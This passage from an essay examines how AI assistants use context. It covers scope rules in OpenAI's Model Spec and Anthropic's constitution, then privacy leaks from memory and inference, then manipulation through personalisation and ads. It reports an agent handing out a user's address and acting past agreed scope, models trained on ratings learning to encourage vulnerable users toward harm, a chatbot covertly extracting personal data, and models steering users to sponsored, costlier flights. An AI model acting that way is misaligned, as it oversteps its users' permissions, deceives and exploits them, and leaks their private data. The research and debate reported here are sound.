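OpenAI also wants a scope to be narrow, following the security principle that a program should have no more access than its task needs, but not so narrow that people get used to confirming everything. Once the user and the assistant have agreed on a scope, the assistant must keep to it, even if stepping outside it appears to be in the user's best interest. It can ask for a wider one. Any agents it hands work to must follow the same limits.

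The Spec proposes keeping the scope as a record, with fields for the tools the assistant may use, the latest time and the maximum cost, plus free text for everything else. Such a record might have protected Robb's minimum price, because ordinary software can compare a number with a limit before an offer goes out. But marketplace bargaining takes place in chat messages, and a program that looks for numbers could miss "I could come down a bit more if you collect today."

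Every scope must also expire, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new one. This is hard to reconcile with a permission called "always allow". Still, an expiry date wouldn't have helped Robb unless it was very soon, since the buyer turned up within a day.

### A trip to London and a full inbox

In OpenAI's longest example of a negotiated scope, a user wants a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March. She asks for flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport, and tells the assistant to book everything through her saved travel account.

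She has clearly authorised the bookings, but the assistant still checks with her once before it starts. It asks whether this summary sounds right: non-stop flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, transfers, a total budget of $4,000, and all bookings within 24 hours.

In that one message, the assistant states its assumption about the flights, proposes a spending limit she hadn't mentioned, and asks for her approval. She can settle all of this in one reply, and the assistant then doesn't need to ask about each booking.

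The summary also contains an assumption that's easy to miss. The assistant plans for her to arrive in London on 15 March, but flights from San Francisco nearly always land the next day, so she would have to leave on the 14th. If she meant to leave on the 15th, she needs two hotel nights, not three. Depending on which reading the assistant picks, she might have to miss a meeting or a dinner at home. A better summary would give the departure date, because users can only catch a wrong guess in a plan if it is stated in words they will notice.

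The other example is harder to judge. A user writes, "Clean up my email by unsubscribing me from newsletters I don't read", and also asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails from the last six months. OpenAI approves of a reply in which the assistant offers to show her the newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotional emails so she can still recover them. It disapproves of a reply in which the assistant agrees and starts unsubscribing and deleting in bulk.

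An impatient user could fairly object that the assistant asked a question after she had told it to delete the messages. She had stated both what she wanted and what the assistant was allowed to do. If she is trying to free up storage, archiving the messages won't help. Many mail services also keep deleted messages in a bin for some weeks, so a mistaken deletion may be less permanent than the example implies.

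The better reason for checking is that parts of the request are unclear. The assistant can see which newsletters she opens but not which she reads, and some people read a whole newsletter in the preview. "Old promotional emails from the last 6 months" could mean everything promotional since the summer, or only the older messages in that period. A short list of newsletters would settle the first question, and she could answer the second in a few words. Archiving also needs her agreement, because she asked for something else.

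As a middle course, the assistant could archive the promotional emails at once, tell her they are ready to delete, and show her the list of newsletters. It would get more done before she has to answer, and she could undo all of it.

### Later versions of the Spec

Those passages come from the edition of 27 October 2025, and OpenAI has since revised the document. On 18 August 2026 it clarified how assistants should treat false premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). A larger revision on 29 October 2026 reorganised the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent.

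The approach seems to have survived OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. In March 2026, before the revision, OpenAI had described the same balance, saying agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects.

The October revision added defaults that bear on Robb's case. Models should support human agency and follow relevant social norms, and Newsroom America reports that the value OpenAI calls "care" includes attending to the circumstances of the people an action affects. Someone selling a friend's keyboard would probably call the friend before giving a stranger the address, even if the friend had said to handle everything. This norm is partly about privacy, but it also concerns how people understand a broad permission.

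Mowshowitz's main criticism is that in many of the new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so a model or a reader can't learn from them what to do when considerations conflict. The London example has a similar weakness, because on almost any view the assistant should check briefly before spending thousands of dollars. A more instructive example would involve a cheap, urgent step just outside the agreed scope while the user is unreachable.

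### Anthropic's constitution and instructions not to ask

Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, leaves more to the model's judgment. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. If a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", deleting only the branches with "old" in their names would be too literal, and deleting whatever looked unused on a shared server would be too liberal.

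The version that Anthropic published in January 2026 also addresses long tasks, where waiting for a person can waste a great deal of time. Claude should look for ways to avoid the wait, such as finding a way to ask someone a question or making its choices clear and reversible, and should keep working in the meantime. It should take special care before destructive actions, because that is when pausing is most likely to be worth the time.

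In the same document, Anthropic rules out high-stakes actions that the people Claude works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. OpenAI's rule depends on what the user and the assistant have agreed, while Anthropic's partly depends on an answer the user hasn't given. Claude has to infer that answer from context, but under this rule the inference can only take permission away. If Claude predicts that the user would object, it has a reason to stop, even when a setting technically allows the action.

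The two tests give the same result for Muse, although neither company's rules govern it. Robb and his agent had no shared understanding that it could accept offers on its own, and he said he expected it to ask first. An agent that predicted his reaction would have paused, regardless of what "always allow" permitted.

Developers who build products on these models can instead encourage them to proceed without asking. OpenAI's August 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5, a model the company has since replaced, included sample instructions for making an agent more persistent. Under these instructions, the agent should not ask the user to confirm its assumptions. It should choose the most reasonable one, proceed, and document it for the user afterwards, on the grounds that it could always adjust later.

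For much programming work this is good advice. A programmer who comes back to a finished draft and a list of assumptions is usually better off than one who finds a question from three hours ago. But the advice assumes that the agent can adjust later, and it can't do that once a stranger has read an address. The guide itself made a similar distinction for shopping agents, suggesting that an agent should need much less uncertainty to ask the user a question when using the checkout and payment tools than when using the search tool.

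A model could also mistake an instruction about preferences for one about permission. A developer who writes "don't ask for clarification" wants the agent to stop asking which font to use, but a model could take the same words as permission to pay an invoice without approval. Under OpenAI's Spec, it shouldn't, because developers can't override the root rule about scope. A developer can avoid the problem by writing separate instructions for preferences and permission, such as "Choose sensible defaults for formatting, but never send anything outside the company without approval."

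### What the rules settle in each case

The table applies the published rules to the cases above.

| Case | What the rules settle | What they leave to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Giving out Robb's address | The agent needs his agreement, because nobody can take the address back | Whether a setting and a template amount to agreement |
| Going below his minimum price | The agent may not do it | Nothing |
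| "Cancel my job" | The agent may not cancel a colleague's job for the user | How good a match has to be if several jobs are hers |
| "Clean up old branches" | The agent should not delete shared branches on a vague request | What counts as old |
| The London trip | One check before spending money | How much detail the summary needs |
| The email clean-up | Caution before bulk deletion | Whether an explicit request to delete is enough |

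OpenAI and Anthropic both want models to use context to understand requests, to avoid needless interruptions, and to be most careful before actions that can't be undone. OpenAI puts more weight on an agreement made in advance, which the user can inspect and software can partly enforce. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment during the work, which is useful when something comes up that no one anticipated.

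Each approach has a typical way of failing. An agreement made in advance can be as poorly understood as Robb's was, and an agent that follows it literally will then do something the user never expected. An agent that relies on judgment can misjudge, and *AGENTABSTAIN* found that most of the models it tested were worse at holding back than at carrying out tasks. Each approach can also make up for the other's failures. For example, a model that noticed that it was odd to send a stranger to someone's home late in the evening could have stopped, even though the setting allowed it.

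### Can an assistant infer permission?

People often give each other permission without saying so. A secretary who has worked for a studio for ten years doesn't ask before ordering more paper. It would be strange if an assistant had to ignore the same kind of evidence, and an assistant that needed explicit permission for every step would be a lot of work to use.

OpenAI's rules leave room for this, since the Spec requires a scope to be understood but doesn't require the user to write out every part of it. The secretary and the owner both know that the secretary orders the paper. The rules exclude a permission that only the assistant believes in. Common ground matters here, as it does for "Sam", because the assistant may have excellent evidence that the owner would agree while she has no idea that it is about to act.

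Past approvals are much better evidence that a user liked the work than that she wants to stop checking it. Suppose the owner has approved twenty contracts in a row, each within a minute. She had a chance to look at each one first and may value that chance, so her approvals don't establish that she'd be happy for the assistant to send the next one unseen. The assistant can settle this by asking once: "You've approved the last 20 without changes. Shall I send standard contracts without asking from now on?"

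The strict version of the rule can stop an assistant from doing something the user would almost certainly want. Suppose the studio's web address expires at midnight, renewal costs $15, and the owner is on a long flight. The assistant can pay but has no permission to spend money. It is 98% sure that she would want to renew, and a lapse would take the studio's website down. Under the value-of-information rule, it should clearly pay. Under OpenAI's rule, it should notify her and wait, because there is no exception for actions outside the scope that seem to be in her best interest. The website would then be down when she lands, and she would probably wish the assistant had renewed the address.

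An assistant could be just as cautious without a strict rule if it counted the lack of permission as a further reason not to act and weighed that against the benefit. For the web address, the benefit would be greater, which seems right. But the assistant would be estimating both sides, and its probabilities are often too high. If it can exceed its permissions whenever it is confident enough, its owner has no firm limits on it, because the assistant decides when they matter. With a strict rule, she knows in advance what it won't do, and she can provide for most of the cases where the rule would prevent a useful action.

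She could, for example, let the assistant spend up to $50 to renew services the studio already uses. That one-sentence rule would also cover next year's renewal. Robb made a similar rule after the buyer's visit, when he told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first.

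## When does inference from context invade privacy?

An assistant can stay within its permissions and still embarrass its user. The studio owner may have allowed it to read her notes and send routine emails, but she would be dismayed if it told Sam Lee about her depression in an email about delivery dates.

The assistant could intrude when it collects the owner's notes, infers something new from them, uses that inference in a reply to her, or passes it to someone else. People may welcome one of these and object to another. For example, the owner might want the assistant to read a pharmacy receipt for her accounts, but not to work out which illness the medicine treats.

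### One diagnosis in three settings

Under Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, whether a flow of information respects privacy depends on the norms of the setting it came from. Each flow has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence or because the law requires it. Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

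Suppose an accountant asks his AI assistant to help him choose a glucose monitor, and tells it that he has type 1 diabetes. A month later he asks it to plan a week of dinners, and it counts the carbohydrates. Then his manager emails to ask what he needs for a company conference. The assistant replies that he has diabetes and would like a fridge in his hotel room.

| | Choosing a monitor | Planning dinners | Replying to the manager |
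|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The accountant | The assistant | The assistant |
| Recipient | The assistant | The accountant | His manager |
| Subject | The accountant | The accountant | The accountant |
| Type of information | A diagnosis | A diagnosis | A diagnosis |
| Terms | For help with his health | For help with his health | To book a room |

Few people would object to the dinner plan, which gives the fact back to the person who supplied it and uses it for much the same purpose. The email reveals it to someone who has power over his pay and hasn't promised to keep it quiet. The same sentence would be fine in an email to his doctor, so a list of "sensitive facts" that the assistant must never mention wouldn't solve the problem.

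The theory works less well where norms are unsettled. People have long had a fairly clear idea of what a doctor may repeat, but they haven't settled what a program with a memory may repeat. It isn't obvious that the assistant counts as a recipient. If it is like a notebook, the accountant told nobody, but a company runs the assistant and stores what he wrote.

### What assistants keep

In June and July 2026, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou tested what five commercial assistants store (*FORGETMENOT*, 2026). They invented two people with about 83 personal facts each and worked those facts into ordinary requests, without asking the assistants to remember anything. They then deleted the chats, left the saved memory in place, and asked about each fact. ChatGPT had kept 81% of the facts and Claude 31%.

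The assistants' memory pages showed users only some of these facts. Asking the assistants directly turned up 21 percentage points more of them, on average. Users can't correct or delete an entry that the page leaves out.

Deleting both the chats and the saved memory didn't always work either. Two days later, ChatGPT still answered 27% of the direct questions correctly, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. Jarin and colleagues chose unusual details to rule out lucky guesses, though some facts, such as a diet, are easier to guess than others. They used only free accounts and two invented people, so the ranking of the assistants may not hold more widely.

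Assistants can also store things by accident. When the researchers pasted in documents containing phrases such as "remember this" and asked for help with the text, the share of facts that Copilot stored rose from 40% to 65%. Someone who wants an old email summarised may not notice that it contains the word "remember".

### What ordinary text gives away

An assistant can infer things that nobody told it. In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a commuter complains online about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

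"Beyond Memorization: Violating Privacy via Inference with Large Language Models" (Staab et al., 2023) tested how well nine models could guess eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth, from about 5,800 comments by 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right 85% of the time, and one of its first three was right 95% of the time. The researchers determined the "right" answers by reading the comments themselves, so these figures measure agreement with careful human readers. They also chose forums where people tend to reveal such things. But they estimated that the models needed a hundredth of the money and 1/240 of the time that people did, so profiling that was once too expensive for most purposes is now cheap.

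Removing names and places from the text only partly protected the writers' privacy. After a commercial tool deleted every location it could find, GPT-4 still identified where 55% of the writers lived, down from 86%. The tool helped most when the writer had stated a fact outright and least when inferring it took subtle reasoning.

GPT-4 is now an old model. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that larger models generally infer attributes better than smaller ones in the same family, though they may do worse than smaller ones from another family. Assistants also see much more than forum comments. In *PriMobiBench* (2026), GPT-5-mini used screenshots from a phone agent's work for 50 invented users to recover 71% of the 25 attributes in their profiles. When the researchers changed some attributes, it found the new value 68% of the time.

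It is harder to say whether an inference intrudes before anyone else learns of it. A good waiter notices that a guest isn't drinking, and an assistant can't understand requests without inferring things. A passing guess about someone's diet does them little harm. But if the assistant saves "probably pregnant" in a profile, the guess can turn up in a later task, a data breach or a lawsuit, and the person may not know it exists. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that earlier research had shown that such inferences are possible, useful and worrying, but not when the people concerned would accept them.

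### Who is reading the reply?

A reply that mentions a personal fact is usually harmless if only the person concerned reads it, though the reply may still be irrelevant or based on a wrong guess. But many people share a screen, a household account or a work assistant. If a man's daughter asks the family assistant for a cake recipe and it suggests one "that suits Dad's diabetes", the reply may reveal his illness to her.

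*PiSAs* (2026) tests systems in which agents work for several users at once. The facts that reached someone who shouldn't have seen them were more often appropriate to the task than irrelevant to it. An assistant that checks only whether a fact is relevant would miss many of these leaks, so it also has to check who will see the answer.

### From memory into an email

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested what models pass on to others. The researchers invented ten people, each with about 147 facts in memory and 46 tasks, such as negotiating a lease. GPT-5 played three people with different attitudes to privacy and, in each role, labelled every fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task. The researchers kept only the labels all three agreed on, so the test covers fairly clear violations.

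The score is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have, over five attempts at each task. It was 15% for GPT-4o, 25% for GPT-5 and 69% for Qwen-3 32B. For instance, models revealed a suspended nursing licence to a landlord and a withheld bonus to an emergency room. GPT-4o leaked least, but it also conveyed only 44% of the facts the recipients needed, compared with 57% for GPT-5.

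These figures are for long use, and the risk from a single email is much lower. GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. Running every task five times raised the 40-task figure to 25%. If every fact were equally likely to leak, five runs would have exposed about 40% (1 − 0.904⁵), so some facts must be much more prone to leak than others.

The model often chose the right subject but included too much detail. In letters to a financial aid office, GPT-5 gave 82% of the necessary financial facts and 14% of the unnecessary ones. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises the CIMemories data because many memories make sense only together and much of the published set lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

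The judge in that test counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it in full. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, also tested for hints. They gave newer models the memories of ten invented people, added records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes or financial distress, and asked for a reply to a routine message about travel, meals or meetings. Another model then read only the reply and guessed what was private about the sender. From the rate of correct guesses, the researchers subtracted the rate they found when the memory held no sensitive records.

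In one example, the user has diabetes, and the reply includes requests for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. A travel coordinator could easily guess the condition, even though the reply never mentions it. The table shows how often at least one of five replies gave away an attribute like this, with and without an instruction not to overshare.

| Model | Named, no instruction | Guessed, no instruction | Named, with instruction | Guessed, with instruction |
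|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10% | 36% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5% | 24% | 1% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 17% | 0% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34% | 54% | 3% | 24% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55% | 60% | 15% | 33% |

The instruction nearly stopped most of the models from naming the attribute, but it was much less effective against hints. Having GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer didn't reliably reduce hints. The gap between naming and hinting partly depends on how the two were defined. For example, a reply that mentioned "insulin" counted as a hint because the word wasn't on the list of names for diabetes. The guessing model was also told to look for private attributes, which a busy hotel clerk probably wouldn't do.

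An assistant can also infer a private fact from records that are harmless separately. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) describes a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A public directory in a third session shows that the code stands for a counselling programme. No single session reveals that the user is going to counselling on that date, so a filter that checks each note as the assistant saves it will block nothing.

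The study built 288 cases of this kind and used them to test six memory systems with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that was told not to volunteer private facts. In 6 to 14% of cases, the model stated the whole secret in at least two of three attempts when given the notes the systems retrieved. When given the full history, it did so in 23% of cases.

Commercial assistants can leak in this way too. Jarin and colleagues got Gemini to send emails containing facts that appeared only in its memory. The emails revealed 59 of the 83 facts, including a miscarriage and a family estrangement. The researchers wrote the prompts to cause leaks, so the result shows that leaks can happen, but not how often.

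### Asking can intrude too

Asking can give the user a choice that inferring would remove. For example, an accountant can say no if the assistant asks him, "Shall I tell your manager about your diabetes?"

An assistant can also ask for more than the task needs. If it is booking a hotel room and asks, "Do you have any medical conditions?", the user has to disclose something or refuse, and a refusal is itself a clue. If he answers, a guess in the assistant's memory becomes a confirmed fact. The assistant could instead ask, "Do you need a fridge in your room?" The hotel can act on the answer without anyone learning why he wants one.

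A question can also reveal what the assistant has inferred. Someone who hasn't told her colleagues that she is pregnant won't want "Should I look for alcohol-free options now?" to appear on a screen they can see. Even a neutrally worded question gives the inference away if the assistant asks only people it thinks are pregnant. Asking everyone who books a group dinner about drinks avoids this.

A chatbot can even use questions to collect personal data. Staab and colleagues set up one that seemed to make ordinary conversation but secretly tried to learn where users lived, their age and their sex. In 224 conversations with simulated users instructed not to reveal these details, it guessed right 59% of the time. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, so real people may be more or less careful.

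If the answer to a question wouldn't change how the assistant does the task, asking it only collects personal data. When the answer would matter, the assistant should weigh its usefulness against the loss of privacy as well as the interruption.

### People who never agreed

The Associated Press report *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* points out that agents do better the more they know about a user, and perhaps also about the user's friends, family and colleagues. An inbox is full of information about these other people, who usually have no say in what the agent reads.

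Suppose Sam Novak emailed the studio's owner to say that his drawings would be late because his mother was ill. Months later, Sam Lee, a client, asks why a project took so long, and the assistant explains in an email that Novak's mother was ill. Neither Novak nor his mother agreed to let a client know. If the assistant had asked the owner for approval first, the owner might have stopped the email, but the owner's approval wouldn't have given the assistant Novak's or his mother's consent.

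Contextual integrity handles this case better than a rule based on the user's consent because it distinguishes the sender from the subject. Novak could expect the owner, and perhaps her secretary or a mail-sorting program, to read his email. He would hardly expect the assistant to save a note about his mother for use with other clients. An assistant could respect that norm by using his message to move the deadline and storing only the new date.

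The tests above provide little evidence about bystanders' privacy. In the experiment with pasted documents, Jarin and colleagues used only the account holder's own information, and Huang and colleagues told the guessing model to distinguish the sender from relatives. An assistant could do well on InferPriv while revealing a great deal about its user's family.

### What the law says about inferences

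European law gives extra protection to information about health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other matters. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from processing it unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

On 1 August 2022, the EU Court of Justice extended this protection to facts that someone could infer. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian law that made the heads of publicly funded organisations declare their private interests, according to VBB's *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* (2022). Publishing a partner's name online could reveal a person's sexual orientation. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* reports that the Court held that Article 9 covers any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal" such facts.

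Read literally, this rule could cover much of an ordinary inbox, since a booking at a halal restaurant may suggest the diner's religion. The UK regulator takes a narrower view. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* quotes its guidance that "it depends on how certain that inference is". The EU Court took a broader view in a later case involving Meta. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* explains that data can qualify whether or not the company meant to process sensitive facts and whether or not the fact revealed is true. A company therefore can't avoid the rule by arguing that its assistant was only guessing.

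The GDPR doesn't apply to what people do purely for personal or household purposes, but it does apply to companies that provide the tools they use. Novak may therefore have rights against the company behind the studio's assistant, though he would first have to find out that it holds a note about him.

People also have rights to see and delete their data. Jarin and colleagues want regulators to apply these rights to everything an assistant remembers about a user, and to require that deleted facts no longer affect its answers.

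### What each remedy costs

Limiting access prevents all four kinds of intrusion at once. On a Mac, Full Disk Access lets an app read protected data such as mail, messages and browsing history. Apple was concerned that agents were reaching such data without users' full knowledge, and in October 2026 it said that users would be able to grant this access only "with very explicit user action", according to Bloomberg's *Apple to Tighten Mac Data Controls in Guard Against AI Agents* (2026). Dent's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* (2026) reports that new disk controls followed in November.

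A clearer choice should prevent some accidental sharing. But Full Disk Access is still broad, and a user who grants it to find one invoice also gives the agent access to years of correspondence. Revoking the permission later doesn't erase what the agent has read. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" such data.

The experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests how much helpfulness a model loses when it has less access to a user's history. Without any history, the model revealed none of the secrets, but it declined all or part of the task in 53% of its answers and scored 0.94 out of 3 for helpfulness. With memory systems that supplied at most five notes, it scored between 1.68 and 1.82, nearly as high as the 1.83 it scored with the full history, and made far fewer disclosures than with the full history. But the model was weak at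 these tasks in every condition, and a more capable one might gain more from the full history.

Another remedy is to keep memories apart, so that the health notes are available for dinner plans but not for work emails. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that adding irrelevant facts to GPT-5's memory increased leaks without making it any better at conveying the necessary ones. Separation could therefore, in principle, protect privacy without making the assistant less useful, but the accountant's assistant might fail to request his fridge when booking a hotel, because the booking is a work matter and the reason for the fridge is medical. Notes can also stop making sense when they are separated. One profile in CIMemories names the user once and afterwards calls him "he", so a later note on its own doesn't show who it is about.

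In InferPriv, a privacy instruction lowered the share of replies that met all the user's relevant needs by only 0.3 to 2.3 points. That may understate the loss, because InferPriv counted only needs that the memories stated explicitly. If the instruction stopped a model from requesting a fridge that it had inferred the user needed, the score wouldn't show it. In CIMemories, stricter instructions reduced leaks but also made models share fewer of the necessary facts.

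Training can make a model more or less likely to reveal private information. In *It Takes Two* (2026), training a small Qwen model on privacy norms cut its leaks in CIMemories from about 26% to under 5% after 48 tasks. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model trained to be more helpful may start volunteering private details, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

Huang and colleagues recommend that an agent explain the risk and get approval before it sends a reply that could reveal something sensitive. With the privacy instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol revealed the sensitive attribute in at least one of five replies in 21% of cases, so between 4% and 21% of its individual replies revealed it. A perfect detector would therefore interrupt a user with something to hide on roughly that share of these emails. That might be tolerable, but a real detector would also raise false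 alarms, and people soon stop reading prompts that are usually harmless.

The assistant can ask the user fewer questions by choosing the less revealing wording by default. It can ask the hotel for a fridge without giving a reason, and the accountant can add the reason later if the hotel wants one. This default is wrong when withholding information is dangerous. If the accountant has a severe nut allergy and the caterer is about to finalize the menu, the assistant should ask him at once whether it may mention the allergy.

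## Can context be used to manipulate the user or the assistant?

An assistant, or the company that runs it, can use context to manipulate the user. For example, an assistant that never mentions the accountant's diabetes to his manager could still use it to sell him an overpriced glucose monitor. An outsider can also manipulate the assistant by planting text in an email or web page that the assistant will read.

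### Learning whom to exploit

A model can learn to exploit people without anyone telling it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on ratings from simulated users. A company might similarly train a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its real users.

In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs or theft, as they might tell a therapist. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a few did so when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The background notes on these few hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to pick them out and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers got the same result when the notes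 didn't mention gullibility, so other cues that separate the two groups seem to be enough.

A made-up example shows why training can lead a model to single out such a small group. Suppose sensible advice earns an average rating of 0.7 from ordinary users and 0.2 from vulnerable ones, while encouragement earns 0.1 from ordinary users and 0.9 from vulnerable ones. If 2% of users are vulnerable, giving everyone sensible advice averages 0.690, and encouraging everyone averages 0.116. Encouraging only the vulnerable users and giving the rest sensible advice averages 0.704. Training rewards even this small gain, but the model can get it only if it can tell from context who is vulnerable.

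This behaviour is also hard to detect. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Adding ordinary safety data to the training didn't help much, even when it made up three quarters of the total.

The researchers designed the vulnerable users to reward bad advice, so the experiment shows what training would do with such users, not how common they are. But training on ratings has probably caused problems in practice too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users too much, and later said that a new reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down had probably contributed. Some models also agree more with users when they have the users' profiles, though that doesn't show that the models target vulnerable people.

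Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit individually because the model usually knows nothing about them. But an assistant that learns from its own users' ratings has the context to treat each user differently.

### Does knowing someone make a model more persuasive?

A model can also use personal facts to choose its arguments. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people each spent about ten minutes debating another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics.

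The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with their personal data than when it was a person without it. That comparison changes both the opponent and the access to data, and GPT-4 might simply be a better debater. Isolating the effect of personal data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it.

The original paper also reported a significant difference there, but it contained a calculation error. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) changed the P value from 0.04 to 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The best estimate is that personal data raised the odds by 49%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. So the experiment doesn't establish that personal data helped GPT-4.

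*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found that personalisation made models slightly more persuasive. In the study, 19 models tried to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the UK. Some models received the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some were also trained with details such as age and party. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no personalisation method added more than 1 point. Telling the models to use facts and evidence had a bigger effect, raising the average shift from 8.3 points with a basic instruction to 10.6. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

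The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since the wide interval in the debate study includes effects close to zero. The format may also matter. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so its choice of arguments mattered. In the larger study, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information. A model that can make that many claims may benefit less from information about the listener.

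The kind of personal data could also matter. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than general ones. In an experiment with political messages, Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from using demographic facts, but in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they agreed that a benefit might appear with better models or methods. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that researchers should ask which kinds of personalisation work and by how much, because a model with personal data can do everything a model without it can, and more.

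The best evidence is that a short profile of the user adds little to the persuasiveness of political arguments. An assistant with access to years of email has far more information. Those emails may show that the user is short of money, grieving or awake at three in the morning, and the assistant could use this to choose when to make an argument as well as how to word it. The debate study and the large UK study didn't test this kind of persuasion.

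### Advertising in the conversation

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

Adults on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans may see ads. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that it chooses ads based on the current conversation and, if the user has personalised ads switched on, may also use past chats and memory. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI asks users to opt in before it personalises their ads. These arrangements may vary by region, since personalised ads were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

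OpenAI labels the ads, keeps them apart from ChatGPT's answers, doesn't show them near conversations about health or politics, and promises that they don't influence the answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* reports that a separate system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads, then another language model reads the chat and suggests ads based on it. Under these rules, the accountant shouldn't see an ad while he is asking about glucose monitors, but it is less clear whether a remembered diagnosis could affect the ads he sees while planning dinners.

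Keeping ads out of the answers seems to make a large difference. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an ebook using a search engine or one of five chatbots. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants tried to identify the books the system had promoted. The detection score is the average share of their guesses that were right, with a zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

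| How sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides that it is doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels had no significant effect on what people chose. People who had used a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered $1 instead. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points. These results offer limited support for such advertising, because the sponsored books were selected at random and were probably no worse than the rest. Real advertisers may pay to promote something worse or more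 expensive.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to recommend one of two equivalent flights. In the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), they suggested favouring certain airlines. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much, yet 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time.

The models also used context against some users. On average, they recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged. Rich travellers mind the extra cost less, but they get no benefit from paying it.

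As OpenAI describes them, ChatGPT's ads are closer to the neutral list in the book experiment than to the persuasive chatbot. OpenAI also tells its models, in its Model Spec, not to pursue revenue for the company. But in September 2026 it began testing "Sponsored Agents". According to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with a business's sponsored agent. The user knows that a seller is behind the agent, which is fairer than hidden promotion, but the results with labels suggest that this knowledge may not protect the user much.

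Users who suspect a bias can defend themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a follow-up to the flight study, found that a short request from the user cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. But many people won't know to ask. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes an earlier study in which users often failed to recognise personalised ads inside a chatbot's replies, and sometimes preferred replies that contained them.

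### What European law forbids

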